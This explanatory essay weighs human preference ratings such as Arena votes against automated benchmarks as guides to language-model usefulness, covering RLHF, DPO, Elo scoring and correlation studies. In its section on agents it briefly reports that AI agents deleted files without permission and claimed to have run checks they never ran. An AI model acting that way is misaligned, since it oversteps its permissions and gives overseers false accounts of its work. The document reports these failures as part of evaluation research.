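# Human preference ratings versus benchmarks as guides to how useful a language model is

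## How preference ratings and benchmarks measure a language model

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word (a "token"). Developers compare these models in two main ways, using benchmarks and preference ratings. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks that a computer scores against known answers or tests. To collect preference ratings, developers ask people to pick the better of two answers to the same question, or to score a single answer. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. Developers also use ratings to train most chatbots, through preference tuning, which adjusts the model to give more answers of the kind people picked.

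The same training can raise a model's preference ratings and lower its benchmark scores. In 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT by tuning its language model GPT-3 on the preferences of about 40 contractors. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, although preference tuning had lowered scores on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. They called this kind of loss an "alignment tax", meaning a fall in benchmark scores that follows from training a model to act as its users intend. Neither result is enough to establish which model was more useful, partly because preference ratings and benchmarks measure different things.

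### Preferred, correct and useful

A medical question shows the difference. Someone asked on HealthTap, an online service staffed by doctors, whether lung reduction surgery would fix their subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which is usually treated with a drainage tube between the ribs. GPT-3 answered that the surgery might improve the condition but was not guaranteed to. Its answer is fluent and suitably cautious, but it leaves open an operation that the doctor had ruled out.

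*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) used a set of 150 medical questions. Four physicians graded GPT-3's answers for accuracy. Members of the public then rated a selection of those answers, mixed with doctors' answers, without knowing the source of each. They judged 87% of the low-accuracy GPT-3 answers to be valid, against 81% of the doctors' answers. The safer reading is that lay readers could not tell GPT-3's weaker answers from doctors' answers. The gap is too small to show a real preference for the weaker answers, and the "low accuracy" category includes answers that most of the physicians marked only "maybe".

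So people can like an incorrect answer. Correctness depends only on the medical facts. Usefulness differs from both, because it is how much the model improves what its users achieve, which for this patient means getting the right treatment.

A language model can answer correctly on its own and still not help people reach the right answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave ten medical scenarios to three language models and to members of the British public who could consult those models. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, in part because they left out symptoms and did not always follow the model's correct suggestions.

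Preference ratings can still reflect usefulness. The readers in Shekar and colleagues' experiment also found GPT-3's answers easier to understand than the doctors', by about half a point on a five-point scale, and patients need to understand an answer to act on it. But Ouyang and colleagues point out that their contractors had not written the prompts, so the contractors may have misjudged what the users wanted.

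### How a benchmark produces a score

Scoring free text by computer is difficult because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, call this the Key Problem and point out that the best automatic tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are the models being tested. Most benchmarks avoid the problem by restricting what counts as an answer.

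Exact match is the crudest method. The scorer compares the model's text with a reference answer, usually after stripping out capitals and punctuation, and awards one point or none. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It takes the precision p (the share of the model's words that appear in the reference) and the recall r (the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer) and combines them:

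F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

DROP is one of the reading tests on which InstructGPT's scores fell. One of its questions is which age group was the second largest in a city, based on a passage that gives the population by age. The reference answer is "25 to 44", and a model that writes exactly those words scores 1. If it writes "Residents aged 25 to 44 came second, with 15.3 percent", three of its ten words match, so precision is 0.3, recall is 1, and a plain word-overlap F1 is about 0.46. Its exact-match score is 0. The longer answer is also correct, and many readers would probably prefer it. Older automatic scores for translation and summaries, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count overlapping runs of words and have much the same weakness.

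Multiple-choice benchmarks don't score the model's phrasing. In HellaSwag, a test of common sense, each item describes a scene (some water skiers, an empty boat) and offers four continuations. The model doesn't have to write anything, because the scorer calculates the probability it assigns to each continuation, averages the log-probability per token so that long options aren't penalised for their length, and takes the option with the highest average as the model's choice. Other set-ups list the options with letters and check which letter the model favours.

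Prompt format can change a benchmark score substantially. Biderman and colleagues tested the same models on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, with and without the answer options listed in the prompt. Listing the options raised the score of Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from Mistral, from 56.7% to 81.3%, but lowered that of Falcon-7B, another open model, from 40.2% to 25.9%, roughly the score expected from guessing. Because a score depends on the prompt format as well as the model, comparing different companies' published scores is risky unless they used the same format.

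Computer code can be checked more reliably. The model writes a function, and the scorer runs it against unit tests, which supply inputs and compare the outputs with the correct ones. Since a model can produce a different attempt each time, developers often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes every test. Pass@1 is the success rate on a single attempt. Tone and wording don't affect the score, but few kinds of task have a practical checker like this.

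Scores also depend on what the prompt contains before the question. A zero-shot prompt gives only the task, perhaps with an instruction. A few-shot prompt puts worked examples first. In its tests of InstructGPT, OpenAI used four extra passages with their questions for DROP and fifteen extra paragraphs for HellaSwag. Examples help most with a model that hasn't been trained to follow instructions, because they are the main indication that the answer should be a few words long rather than an essay.

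### From votes to a ranking

Preference ratings come from paid raters or from the public. OpenAI's contractors scored each answer from 1 to 7 and ranked the answers to each prompt against each other. The best-known public source is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena. It had gathered about 240,000 votes by January 2024 (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and picks a winner, calls a tie or marks both as equally bad. The site names the models only after the visitor votes, which keeps a model's reputation from influencing the vote, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026).

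To turn the votes into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. Each language model gets a single number for its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning. Only the difference in strength affects the odds, so an analyst can set one model's strength to zero and measure the others relative to it. A computer then searches for the strengths that make the actual votes most probable. Arena pairs models of similar strength more often because the results of those contests are the least certain, and it reweights the votes to compensate for the uneven pairing.

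Solving the formula for the gap a − b gives the log-odds of winning, ln(P / (1 − P)). InstructGPT's 85% win rate means odds of 0.85/0.15, or about 5.67 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 5.67 is about 1.73. Leaderboards usually show the gap on the Elo scale, borrowed from chess, on which 400 points mean odds of 10 to 1. One unit of log-odds equals 400/ln(10), or about 174 points, so an 85% win rate is a lead of about 301 points, while a 60% win rate is a lead of only about 70.

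The scale records how often people prefer a model, but not how strongly, so a model whose answers were always slightly better would win every time. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) asked raters to mark the strength of each preference. They discarded the weakest preferences and treated the rest as wins and losses of equal weight. The scores can also fail to reflect absolute quality. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) analyzes Arena votes, counting a tie as half a win for each side and leaving out "both bad" votes, so when a voter judges both answers bad, neither model's score changes.

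The method also assumes that one number per model is enough. If A beats B 85% of the time and B beats C 85% of the time, the formula predicts that A beats C about 97% of the time, whatever people were asking about. Real votes may not fit this pattern, because one model could easily be better than another at code and worse at letters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) lists two further conditions: the comparisons must be an unbiased sample, and a chain of match-ups must link every model to every other.

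### Training a model on preferences

The Bradley-Terry formula is also used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of preference tuning. The method starts with a model that can only continue text. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), an untuned Llama model from Meta was given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly named George W. Bush, but the answer was poor because it ran on into stray web text about governors, an internet gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties.

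Developers first train the model to imitate good answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning. For InstructGPT, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with answers written by contractors. To provide comparisons, contractors then ranked between four and nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs, so this method collects comparisons quickly.

OpenAI used the pairs to train a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, r. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

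−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The reward model's training loss applies the Bradley-Terry model to answers instead of language models. If the reward model scores the chosen answer 1.73 higher than the rejected one, it is in effect predicting an 85% chance that a rater would choose it, and the loss is about 0.16. If it scores the chosen answer 1.73 lower, the loss is about 1.90, and training makes a large correction.

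The formula does not account for whether an answer is true. As Lambert notes, the chosen answer is often just the better of those compared, and all of them may be wrong. The ratings are also noisy. OpenAI's reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose ratings they had not been trained on about 70% of the time. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so there wasn't much more to predict.

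In the last stage the model writes answers to a fresh batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No human reads these answers. The basic objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where x is a prompt, y an answer, π the model in training and π₀ the model at the start of this stage. E is an average over prompts and over the answers π gives to them. The KL divergence measures how far π has moved from its starting point: it is the average, over π's own answers, of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)). The coefficient β sets the price of moving.

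OpenAI set the penalty coefficient β to 0.02. If training makes an answer 100 times more probable than it was at the start, the log ratio is about 4.6 and the penalty is about 0.09, so a reward gain of 0.1 would outweigh it. Bai and colleagues set their coefficient to 0.001 and suspected they might not need the penalty at all.

The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on answers resembling those in its training data. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) add in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty preserves variety. Without it, a model may settle on a single high-scoring answer. Training too hard against the reward model can also keep raising the scores it gives while true quality falls, which researchers call overoptimisation.

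Rafailov and colleagues' own method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model directly on the comparison pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model. The quantity β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) replaces r in the loss above. In theory DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, and it depends just as heavily on the raters' choices.

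Lambert describes preference tuning as now only one part of training, alongside supervised fine-tuning and a newer stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The newer stage suits tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result, which is close to how a benchmark works. Many current models have therefore been trained towards both human preferences and benchmark-like checks, so it is harder than it was in 2022 to tell what effect either kind of training had.

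Researchers disagree about which measure to trust. Chiang and colleagues favour ratings, arguing that real requests are open-ended and many have no definitive answer for a benchmark to check. Those who prefer benchmarks can reply that a rater may pick a false answer because it reads well, whereas good prose doesn't affect a score based on an answer key. Others would trust neither without measuring results. In medicine, for example, Bean and colleagues advise testing the systems with real users before releasing them to the public.

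## The case that preference ratings are the better guide to usefulness

People who trust preference ratings over benchmarks usually argue that most of what users ask for is open-ended, such as a story, an email or ideas for a career change. Benchmarks mostly cover tasks that a computer can score. A computer can't easily score an email, but a person can read two and say which is better. If this is right, people's judgements should follow usefulness more closely than benchmark scores do. Ouyang and colleagues made a similar argument for InstructGPT in 2022, and the founders of Arena built a public ranking on similar reasoning a year later.

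### What OpenAI's customers asked for

The InstructGPT team looked at prompts that customers had typed into OpenAI's Playground, a web page for trying out its models. Contractors sorted a large set of these prompts by type. Generating text made up 45.6% and brainstorming 11.2%, or about 57% together, while classification and question answering made up about 18%. The remaining quarter was mostly chat, rewriting and summarising.

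OpenAI's researchers wrote one sample prompt, meant to resemble real users' prompts, for a short story about a bear who goes to the beach and befriends a seal. Nobody can write an answer key for such a story. According to Ouyang and colleagues, public test sets lean towards classification and question answering because those tasks are easy to score automatically, so a model could do well on them and still write dull stories.

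The mix matters because a small gain on common requests can outweigh a larger loss on rarer ones. Suppose preference tuning makes a model 10 points worse, on some scale of quality, at classification and question answering, and changes nothing in the remaining quarter of requests. Averaged over everything customers ask for, the loss is 0.18 × 10 = 1.8 points. The gain g on generation and brainstorming that would cancel it satisfies

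0.57 × g = 1.8

which makes g about 3.2 points. On these figures, a tuned model that writes slightly better comes out ahead of an untuned one that is noticeably better at answering questions.

The calculation depends on three assumptions. The first is that a point of quality in a story is worth as much as a point of quality in a factual answer, though no scale covers both. The second is that requests matter in proportion to how often people make them. If a wrong answer to a question harms the user five times as much as a comparable flaw in a story, the break-even gain rises from 3.2 points to nearly 16. The third is that a fall in benchmark scores reflects a loss that customers would notice.

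The usage figures also have weaknesses. OpenAI left out prompts from customers' finished products and capped each user at 200 prompts, so a company that used GPT-3 to sort a million support tickets would barely have counted toward the 18%. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had begun with its own employees. The figures reflect what early customers tried, which may differ from what they came to rely on.

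### InstructGPT against its rivals

Human raters preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time, give or take 3 points, on prompts from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. Both models have the same architecture and 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), so any difference comes from the tuning.

Untuned GPT-3 is a weak baseline, though, because it was trained only to continue text. OpenAI also tested InstructGPT against GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt that demonstrated instruction following. Two researchers each spent an hour writing candidate prompts, and the team kept the one that scored highest with the reward model. InstructGPT won 71% of the time against this version, which cuts its Elo lead from about 301 points to about 156, so the prompt closed roughly half the gap.

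The contractors also preferred an InstructGPT with only 1.3 billion parameters to the full-size GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that preference tuning had done more to make the models helpful than a hundredfold increase in size, though tuning the largest model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. But they inferred helpfulness from which answers the contractors preferred, and whether that inference is sound is the question in dispute.

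When one model attempts a task and the other doesn't, the response people prefer will nearly always be the more useful one. Given a short program and asked the purpose of one of its lists, GPT-3 replied with four multiple-choice options and stopped, while InstructGPT explained the list, though not quite correctly. Asked in French for a story about a frog who travels through time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments, which are useless to someone who wants a story, while InstructGPT started on the story. The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the difference, and GPT-3 does answer the program question about half the time. It's much less obvious that preference and usefulness agree when both models do the task competently, as current chatbots usually do.

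The comparison most relevant to benchmarks used FLAN and T0, two public collections of academic tasks that rewrite existing test sets, such as those for question answering, as instructions. OpenAI tuned separate copies of the full-size GPT-3 on about a million examples from each collection and kept the version of each that its reward model scored highest. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. When they scored answers from 1 to 7, the FLAN and T0 models did about as well as GPT-3 with its few-shot prompt.

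Ouyang and colleagues give two explanations. Academic collections are full of task types that make up only 18% of use, and they lack the variety of real requests. The researchers still suggest that the most broadly capable model would learn from both academic tasks and real requests.

Preference tuning doesn't explain all of InstructGPT's lead here. OpenAI had another model that received only supervised fine-tuning, mostly on prompts like the customers' own. That model beat the FLAN model about 70% of the time and the T0 model about 73%. InstructGPT beat the supervised model 73% of the time. So training on realistic requests seems to have helped about as much as training on preferences. The result is good evidence that academic tasks are a poor match for what customers wanted, but weaker evidence that preference ratings measure how much the answers helped them.

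### Preference as both target and yardstick

One objection to all of these win rates is that OpenAI trained InstructGPT to produce answers its contractors would prefer, then asked its contractors which answers they preferred. The FLAN and T0 models had no such training. The win rates therefore prove that InstructGPT's training worked, but not that anyone was better off.

OpenAI could rule out the narrowest version of the objection, that InstructGPT had merely learned the quirks of 40 people. It hired a second group of contractors, who had supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test, and they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first group did. The reward models also predicted unfamiliar contractors' ratings with roughly 70% accuracy, only a little below the 72.4% for contractors whose ratings they had trained on. The preferences InstructGPT learned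 were therefore fairly general, but they could still be mistaken, and new raters working from the same written instructions may well miss the same errors.

When collecting training data, OpenAI told contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user. For the final evaluation, it told them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness, which made the evaluation criteria somewhat stricter than the training criteria.

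Besides giving their preferences, the contractors recorded whether each answer attempted the right task, whether it kept to explicit limits such as a maximum of two paragraphs, and whether it made things up. In tasks such as summarising, where the prompt contains everything the answer needs and can be used to check it, they found invented facts in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's. InstructGPT also attempted the right task and kept to the limits more often. A summary that is the requested length and sticks to the source is more useful to the person who asked for it.

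These ratings make it hard to argue that people preferred InstructGPT's answers only for their appealing style. However, the ratings came from the same contractors who gave the preferences, and the figures combine models of all sizes. Results did vary by size on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but the version with 1.3 billion parameters did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. The contractors had preferred that version's answers to those of a GPT-3 more than 100 times larger.

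The contractors also couldn't see how customers used the answers. Early in the project, OpenAI had asked them to mark potentially harmful answers, but it dropped the question because they had to speculate too much about how customers would use the text. An answer's usefulness also depends on how people use it.

### Arena's argument and method

Arena removes one weakness of this design, because its voters write their own prompts and presumably know what they wanted. About a week after the site opened in late April 2023, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues published a first ranking of nine models, based on 4,700 votes, in *Chatbot Arena: Benchmarking LLMs in the Wild with Elo Ratings* (2023). They argued that people have to compare replies to open-ended requests because a program can hardly judge them. Chiang and colleagues (2024) add that fixed test sets can leak into a model's training data over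 time, which makes scores unreliable, whereas Arena's visitors keep supplying new prompts.

Chiang and colleagues ask Arena's voters to compare two models' answers because they saw no way to hold a large, changing public to one scoring standard. A visitor who can't decide after one answer from each can keep talking to both models until one seems better. To keep the models anonymous, Arena's operators discard conversations that name a model or company. Many of the models are also fixed versions, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* points out, so votes from different months apply to the same model.

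Visitors' prompts vary widely. When Chiang and colleagues grouped them by topic, they found about 600 clusters, the largest of which held only 1% of the total. They then compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b, a weaker open model, on 30 prompts from each of several clusters, using another version of GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python but 53% of the time on film recommendations, so easy requests hardly distinguish the two models. A ranking by votes therefore depends on how many visitors ask for something difficult, and someone who only wants film recommendations can mostly ignore it.

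### How good the votes are

The argument so far depends on people being able to judge what they read. To test that, Chiang and colleagues took 160 contests between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models and asked graduate students at Berkeley to judge them again. These experts, who didn't know which model had written which answer, checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each pair. They agreed with the original voters between 73% and 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues take this as confirmation that the votes are of decent quality.

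Those figures look less impressive given how lopsided the contests were. Against Llama-2-13b, voters chose GPT-4-Turbo 81.2% of the time and one of the experts chose it 89.4% of the time. If both had picked at random at those rates, they would both have chosen GPT-4-Turbo in about 73% of contests (0.812 × 0.894) and both rejected it in another 2%, so they would have agreed about 75% of the time, ignoring ties. They actually agreed 72.8% of the time. In the other three pairings of voters with an expert, agreement was about 5 to 12 percentage points higher than expected by chance, calculated the same way.

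Voters and experts agreed about which model was better, but there is only modest evidence that they agreed about which answer was better. Arena's ranking can tolerate this to some extent, because it requires agreement only about models. If voters make mistakes at random, thousands of votes will still put the models in the right order, though the gaps between them will shrink. The data show something like this shrinkage. The voters' 81% win rate over Llama-2-13b is a lead of about 254 Elo points, while the experts' 87% and 89% are leads of about 329 and 370.

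More votes won't cancel out mistakes that all favour the same kind of answer. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall in agreement to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. To address such errors, Arena introduced an optional ranking in July 2026 that combines votes with fact-checking. Its software extracts individual claims from the answers, and search agents estimate the probability that each one is true. Across more than 2 million claims, models' factual accuracy scores had only a weak positive correlation with their vote scores. Answers in ordinary text contests averaged five checkable claims, of which 87% were true, leaving about two false claims in every three answers.

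The new ranking gives factual accuracy a weight of 25% and votes 75%. Arena keeps the votes because a model could get a perfect accuracy score by declining to say anything informative, and people would rightly vote it down. This is a reasonable defence of preference ratings, but it claims less than the founders did at first, because it treats both votes and accuracy scores as incomplete measures.

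Using a language model as the judge would cost less, and in the 2024 check GPT-4's verdicts matched the voters' about 76% of the time, roughly as often as the experts' did. But in September 2026 Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. That bias is a serious flaw when ranking models against each other, and human voters don't have it.

In June 2026, Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive and one of its founders, reported in *$100M in eight months* that Arena had collected more than 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, up from 240,000 votes at the start of 2024. The title refers to annualised revenue from selling evaluations, so the company now also has a commercial stake in the argument. A sample this large makes random error small, but it does less to correct for who chooses to vote (in 2024 the founders expected mostly hobbyists and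 researchers) or for developers who tune their models to win votes.

Angelopoulos also compares voting on the site to democracy, as a way for people to steer AI towards their values. That argument is separate from the one about usefulness. A preference can't really be mistaken when the aim is to let the public decide how chatbots should behave, but voters can be wrong about which chatbot will help someone get the right treatment or finish a report.

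### What people ask chatbots for now

The usage figures behind the InstructGPT argument predate ChatGPT. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used an automated classifier to sort messages from about 1.1 million conversations on personal accounts. By mid-2025, practical guidance made up about 29% of messages, writing 24%, seeking information 24%, and technical help, which includes programming and mathematics, around 5%. The same three uses still led a year later, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), and images and other media had risen to 7.8%.

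The break-even gain depends on how requests are sorted. If guidance and writing count as open-ended (53%) and information and technical help as checkable (29%), most requests lack an answer key, much as in 2022, and a gain of about 5.5 points on the open-ended requests offsets a 10-point loss on the checkable ones. But practical guidance includes tutoring and health advice, and both can be wrong. If guidance counts as checkable too, writing alone would need a gain of about 24 points to offset a 10-point loss on checkable requests.

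Answers to open-ended requests often contain factual claims. Arena found at least one checkable claim in 76% of the text contests it audited. An answer key can't score a fitness plan or a history lesson as a whole, but much of the content is true or false, and the person who asked is often the least able to tell which. The case for preference ratings is stronger for writing. In about two-thirds of the writing requests in Chatterji and colleagues' data, users ask ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise work on text they supplied, and people can usually tell whether they like a new version of their own email.

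The claim that benchmarks neglect common work has held up better. The University of Sydney's *What are people actually doing with AI* describes a study by Justin Miller and Wenjia Tang. They compared the benchmarks that leading developers cite with a survey of 18,000 Danish workers and a set of more than four million Claude prompts. Of the 100 most common tasks, 58.9% involved reviewing someone's work, such as checking a report for tone and clarity. As of 2025, Miller and Tang found no major benchmark for reviewing work or for putting data into a required format. Of the four existing tests they thought closest to real use, two rank models by human votes. Another is SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, so they didn't find that votes were the better measure for everything.

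Programming fits the argument least well, because unit tests can check much of it. Its share of use depends heavily on the product. It was 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in 2025. On Anthropic's Claude it was the top use in February 2026, at 35%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) instead sorts conversations by what they produce, and finds that code and other technical work account for about a sixth. Explanations are the largest category at 17%, followed by documents at 15%. That count excludes Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers.

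InstructGPT's prompts came from the customers of a service for developers. The closest match today is the traffic that businesses send to a model through their own software. In 2025 Anthropic found that this traffic leaned towards coding and office administration, and that 77% of business uses handed the model a task to complete, compared with about half of uses on its chat site. In many such cases the output may go straight to a program, with no reader to prefer one answer to another.

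People are also handing over longer jobs. Anthropic reports that the median user goes through 13 rounds of back-and-forth to produce a blog post in Claude's chat and office products, but uses a single prompt in Claude Code. The Claude Code user then judges a finished product without having seen the many steps that led to it. When Arena launched a leaderboard for agents in June 2026, it ranked them using a method it calls causal tracing instead of votes between pairs of answers. The method treats an agent as a system of several components and uses records of people's real sessions. By October, Arena had compared 27 models across 90,000 such sessions. The failures it lists include agents deleting files without permission and claiming to have run checks they never ran. Someone comparing two finished reports would have no way of noticing that the checks were never run.

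## The case that benchmarks are the better guide to usefulness

The main reason to trust benchmarks over preference ratings is that an automatic test can show that an agent's work is faulty even when the agent reports that it checked everything. However convincing the report sounds, it doesn't affect the score. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions, not how models perform in long tasks with real consequences. Tests are also cheap, precise and easy to repeat.

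Supporters of benchmarks can also argue that benchmark scores already predict preference ratings, so collecting ratings adds little. This is hard to combine with the first argument, because if readers easily fall for wrong answers, a benchmark's agreement with them is weak evidence that it measures usefulness. The argument is more persuasive to people who trust ratings, since by their standard a benchmark may do nearly as well for much less money.

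### Cost and precision

MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects, has about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. If a model gets half of them right, the 95% margin of error is about 0.9 percentage points. Human votes are scarcer. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents each train a chatbot, then asked people to compare the chatbots. Each chatbot took part in between 213 and 276 usable comparisons. With 250 votes, a win rate near 50% has a margin of about 6 percentage points, or 43 Elo points, which is too wide to separate two similar models. Small benchmarks can be imprecise too. The margin for AIME 2026, a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, can be as wide as 18 percentage points.

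Repeating a benchmark requires only the same questions and code. When the agents produced new versions of their chatbots a week later, Huang and colleagues scored them on the same benchmarks as before. The second round of voting used different questions, so the researchers had to include one unchanged model in both rounds to make the votes comparable.

Developers can also shrink a test. Gan, Held and Yang (2026), in *Putting HUMANS first*, ran 18 audio models, which people talk to instead of typing, through 40 tasks with about 16,000 examples. This took about 1,520 hours of GPU time and $2,400 in fees. They then looked for small sets of examples that could stand in for the rest. Scores on the best set of 50 had a correlation of 0.93 with the full scores, for models that had played no part in the selection. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise together in a perfectly straight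 line, 0 means no such relationship, and −1 means that one falls steadily as the other rises.)

### Do benchmarks predict preferences?

Researchers introduced older automatic scores such as BLEU and ROUGE on the premise that they matched human judgement, but later studies found the relationship much less simple. In *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025) asked how well automatic scores match human judgement of chatbots, and, for example, which tests would show whether a model was getting better at career advice.

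They used four versions of Meta's Llama 2 Chat, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters, all trained with supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. They collected 160 benchmark scores per model from more than 20 collections, including MMLU, HellaSwag, DROP and the coding test HumanEval. The 160 scores don't all come from separate tests, because each MMLU subject is counted separately and some questions are scored in two ways.

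The human ratings came from 2,104 paid annotators, who compared the Llama models' answers with GPT-3.5's in 11,291 single-turn and 2,081 multi-turn comparisons. The prompts included factual questions, requests for soup recipes, and a request to make a complaint about parking sound friendlier. At least three annotators judged each comparison, on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer Llama) to 7 (strongly prefer GPT-3.5). Schaeffer and colleagues averaged these ratings within each of 55 categories and subcategories, then correlated every benchmark score with each category's average rating across the four models.

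Most benchmarks correlated strongly with human preferences. HellaSwag, DROP, ARC's science questions, and MMLU's nutrition and sociology questions were among the closest matches. In three categories (adversarial dishonesty, adversarial harmfulness and safety), annotators tended to prefer models with lower benchmark scores. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may break safety rules more easily, or that the safety tests may be poor.

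Language assistance and open question answering did not correlate with most benchmarks. The gap in language assistance is serious because this category includes rewording a sentence the user has supplied, which is close to what most people who bring writing to ChatGPT want.

For each category, the researchers also fitted a linear formula to the benchmark scores of three models and used it to predict the annotators' rating of the fourth. Most predictions were close. The researchers warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, since each formula had about 150 inputs and was fitted to only three models.

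### What four models can show

The four Llama models differ mainly in size. Larger models tend to do better on tests and to write answers that people prefer, so almost any two measures of quality will correlate across the group. Larger models also use more electricity per answer, so electricity use would probably correlate strongly with the annotators' preferences too, even though it doesn't measure usefulness.

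Correlations across only a few models can also arise by chance. Huang and colleagues note that with ten models, a correlation must exceed about 0.65 to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 5% level. With four models, it must exceed 0.95. If only rank order counts, even perfect agreement among four models is not significant at that level, because two random orderings match exactly, or exactly in reverse, one time in twelve. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated 8,800 correlations (160 × 55), and chance alone would produce a perfect match in rank order in about 370 of them.

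Schaeffer and colleagues also applied singular value decomposition to the 8,800 correlations. This method breaks a table of numbers into independent patterns and measures the strength of each, called its singular value. Only three singular values were above zero, which they interpret as three underlying dimensions of performance, the largest being general ability.

The number three follows from having four models. Calculating a correlation involves subtracting the average of a measure's four scores from each score. The four results add up to zero, so any three of them determine the fourth. The correlations therefore can't contain more than three independent patterns, however many measures there are. Random scores would also have given three, and a fifth model would have allowed four.

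Benchmarks overlap heavily, though the Llama data covered too few models to establish this. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) analyzed scores for 60 models on 44 tasks and found that eight factors captured most of the variation.

The predictions have a similar weakness. When the 13- or 34-billion-parameter model is left out, the formula only has to place it between a smaller model and a larger one. A formula based on size alone might do as well.

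### Comparing models and tuning one model

Even if win rates and benchmark scores were perfectly correlated across models, a change that raises one model's win rate might not raise its benchmark score. The invented figures below show four models before and after preference tuning, with win rates against a fixed rival.

| Model size | Benchmark score before | Benchmark score after | Win rate before | Win rate after |
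|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 40 | 37 | 20% | 35% |
| 13 billion | 50 | 47 | 30% | 45% |
| 34 billion | 60 | 57 | 40% | 55% |
| 70 billion | 70 | 67 | 50% | 65% |

The correlation between score and win rate is exactly 1 across the four untuned models, also 1 across the four tuned models, and still 0.75 across all eight. Yet tuning lowered every model's score and raised every model's win rate.

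Let S be the number of steps up in size, from 0 to 3, and let T be 1 for a tuned model and 0 otherwise. The table then follows

score = 40 + 10S − 3T

win rate = 20 + 10S + 15T

Increasing a model's size raises both its preference rating and its benchmark scores, while tuning moves the two in opposite directions. Models vary widely in size, so size largely determines the correlation between the two measures across models. But when a developer is deciding whether to release a tuned version of a model, the size is already fixed, so only the effects of tuning matter.

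All four models in Schaeffer and colleagues' study had gone through RLHF, so T was 1 throughout. The study couldn't have detected an alignment tax of the same size on every model, because such a tax would have left the correlations unchanged. DROP was among the benchmarks that best matched preferences across the Llama models, but preference tuning lowered InstructGPT's score on it while raising its win rate.

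*RSI Arena* reports both human ratings and benchmark results for chatbots trained by ten agents. Each agent had six days to train a chatbot from the same NVIDIA model with 30 billion parameters, so size can't explain any correlation among the chatbots. Huang and colleagues measured each chatbot's progress on 12 benchmarks as a percentage of the gap between the untuned model and NVIDIA's own chatbot version. Across the ten chatbots, this progress had a rank correlation of 0.73 with human ratings, which is better evidence for benchmarks than the Llama study provides.

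Each agent then received the votes on its own chatbot and three more days to improve it. The correlation between the change in benchmark progress and the change in rating was −0.19, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero for ten models. The chatbot trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash gained 68 rating points relative to NVIDIA's but lost 18 points of benchmark progress, mostly because many of its answers no longer ended in the format that the scoring program reads. The one trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained 172 rating points and only 4 points of benchmark progress. Its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, though the ratings are adjusted for length and formatting.

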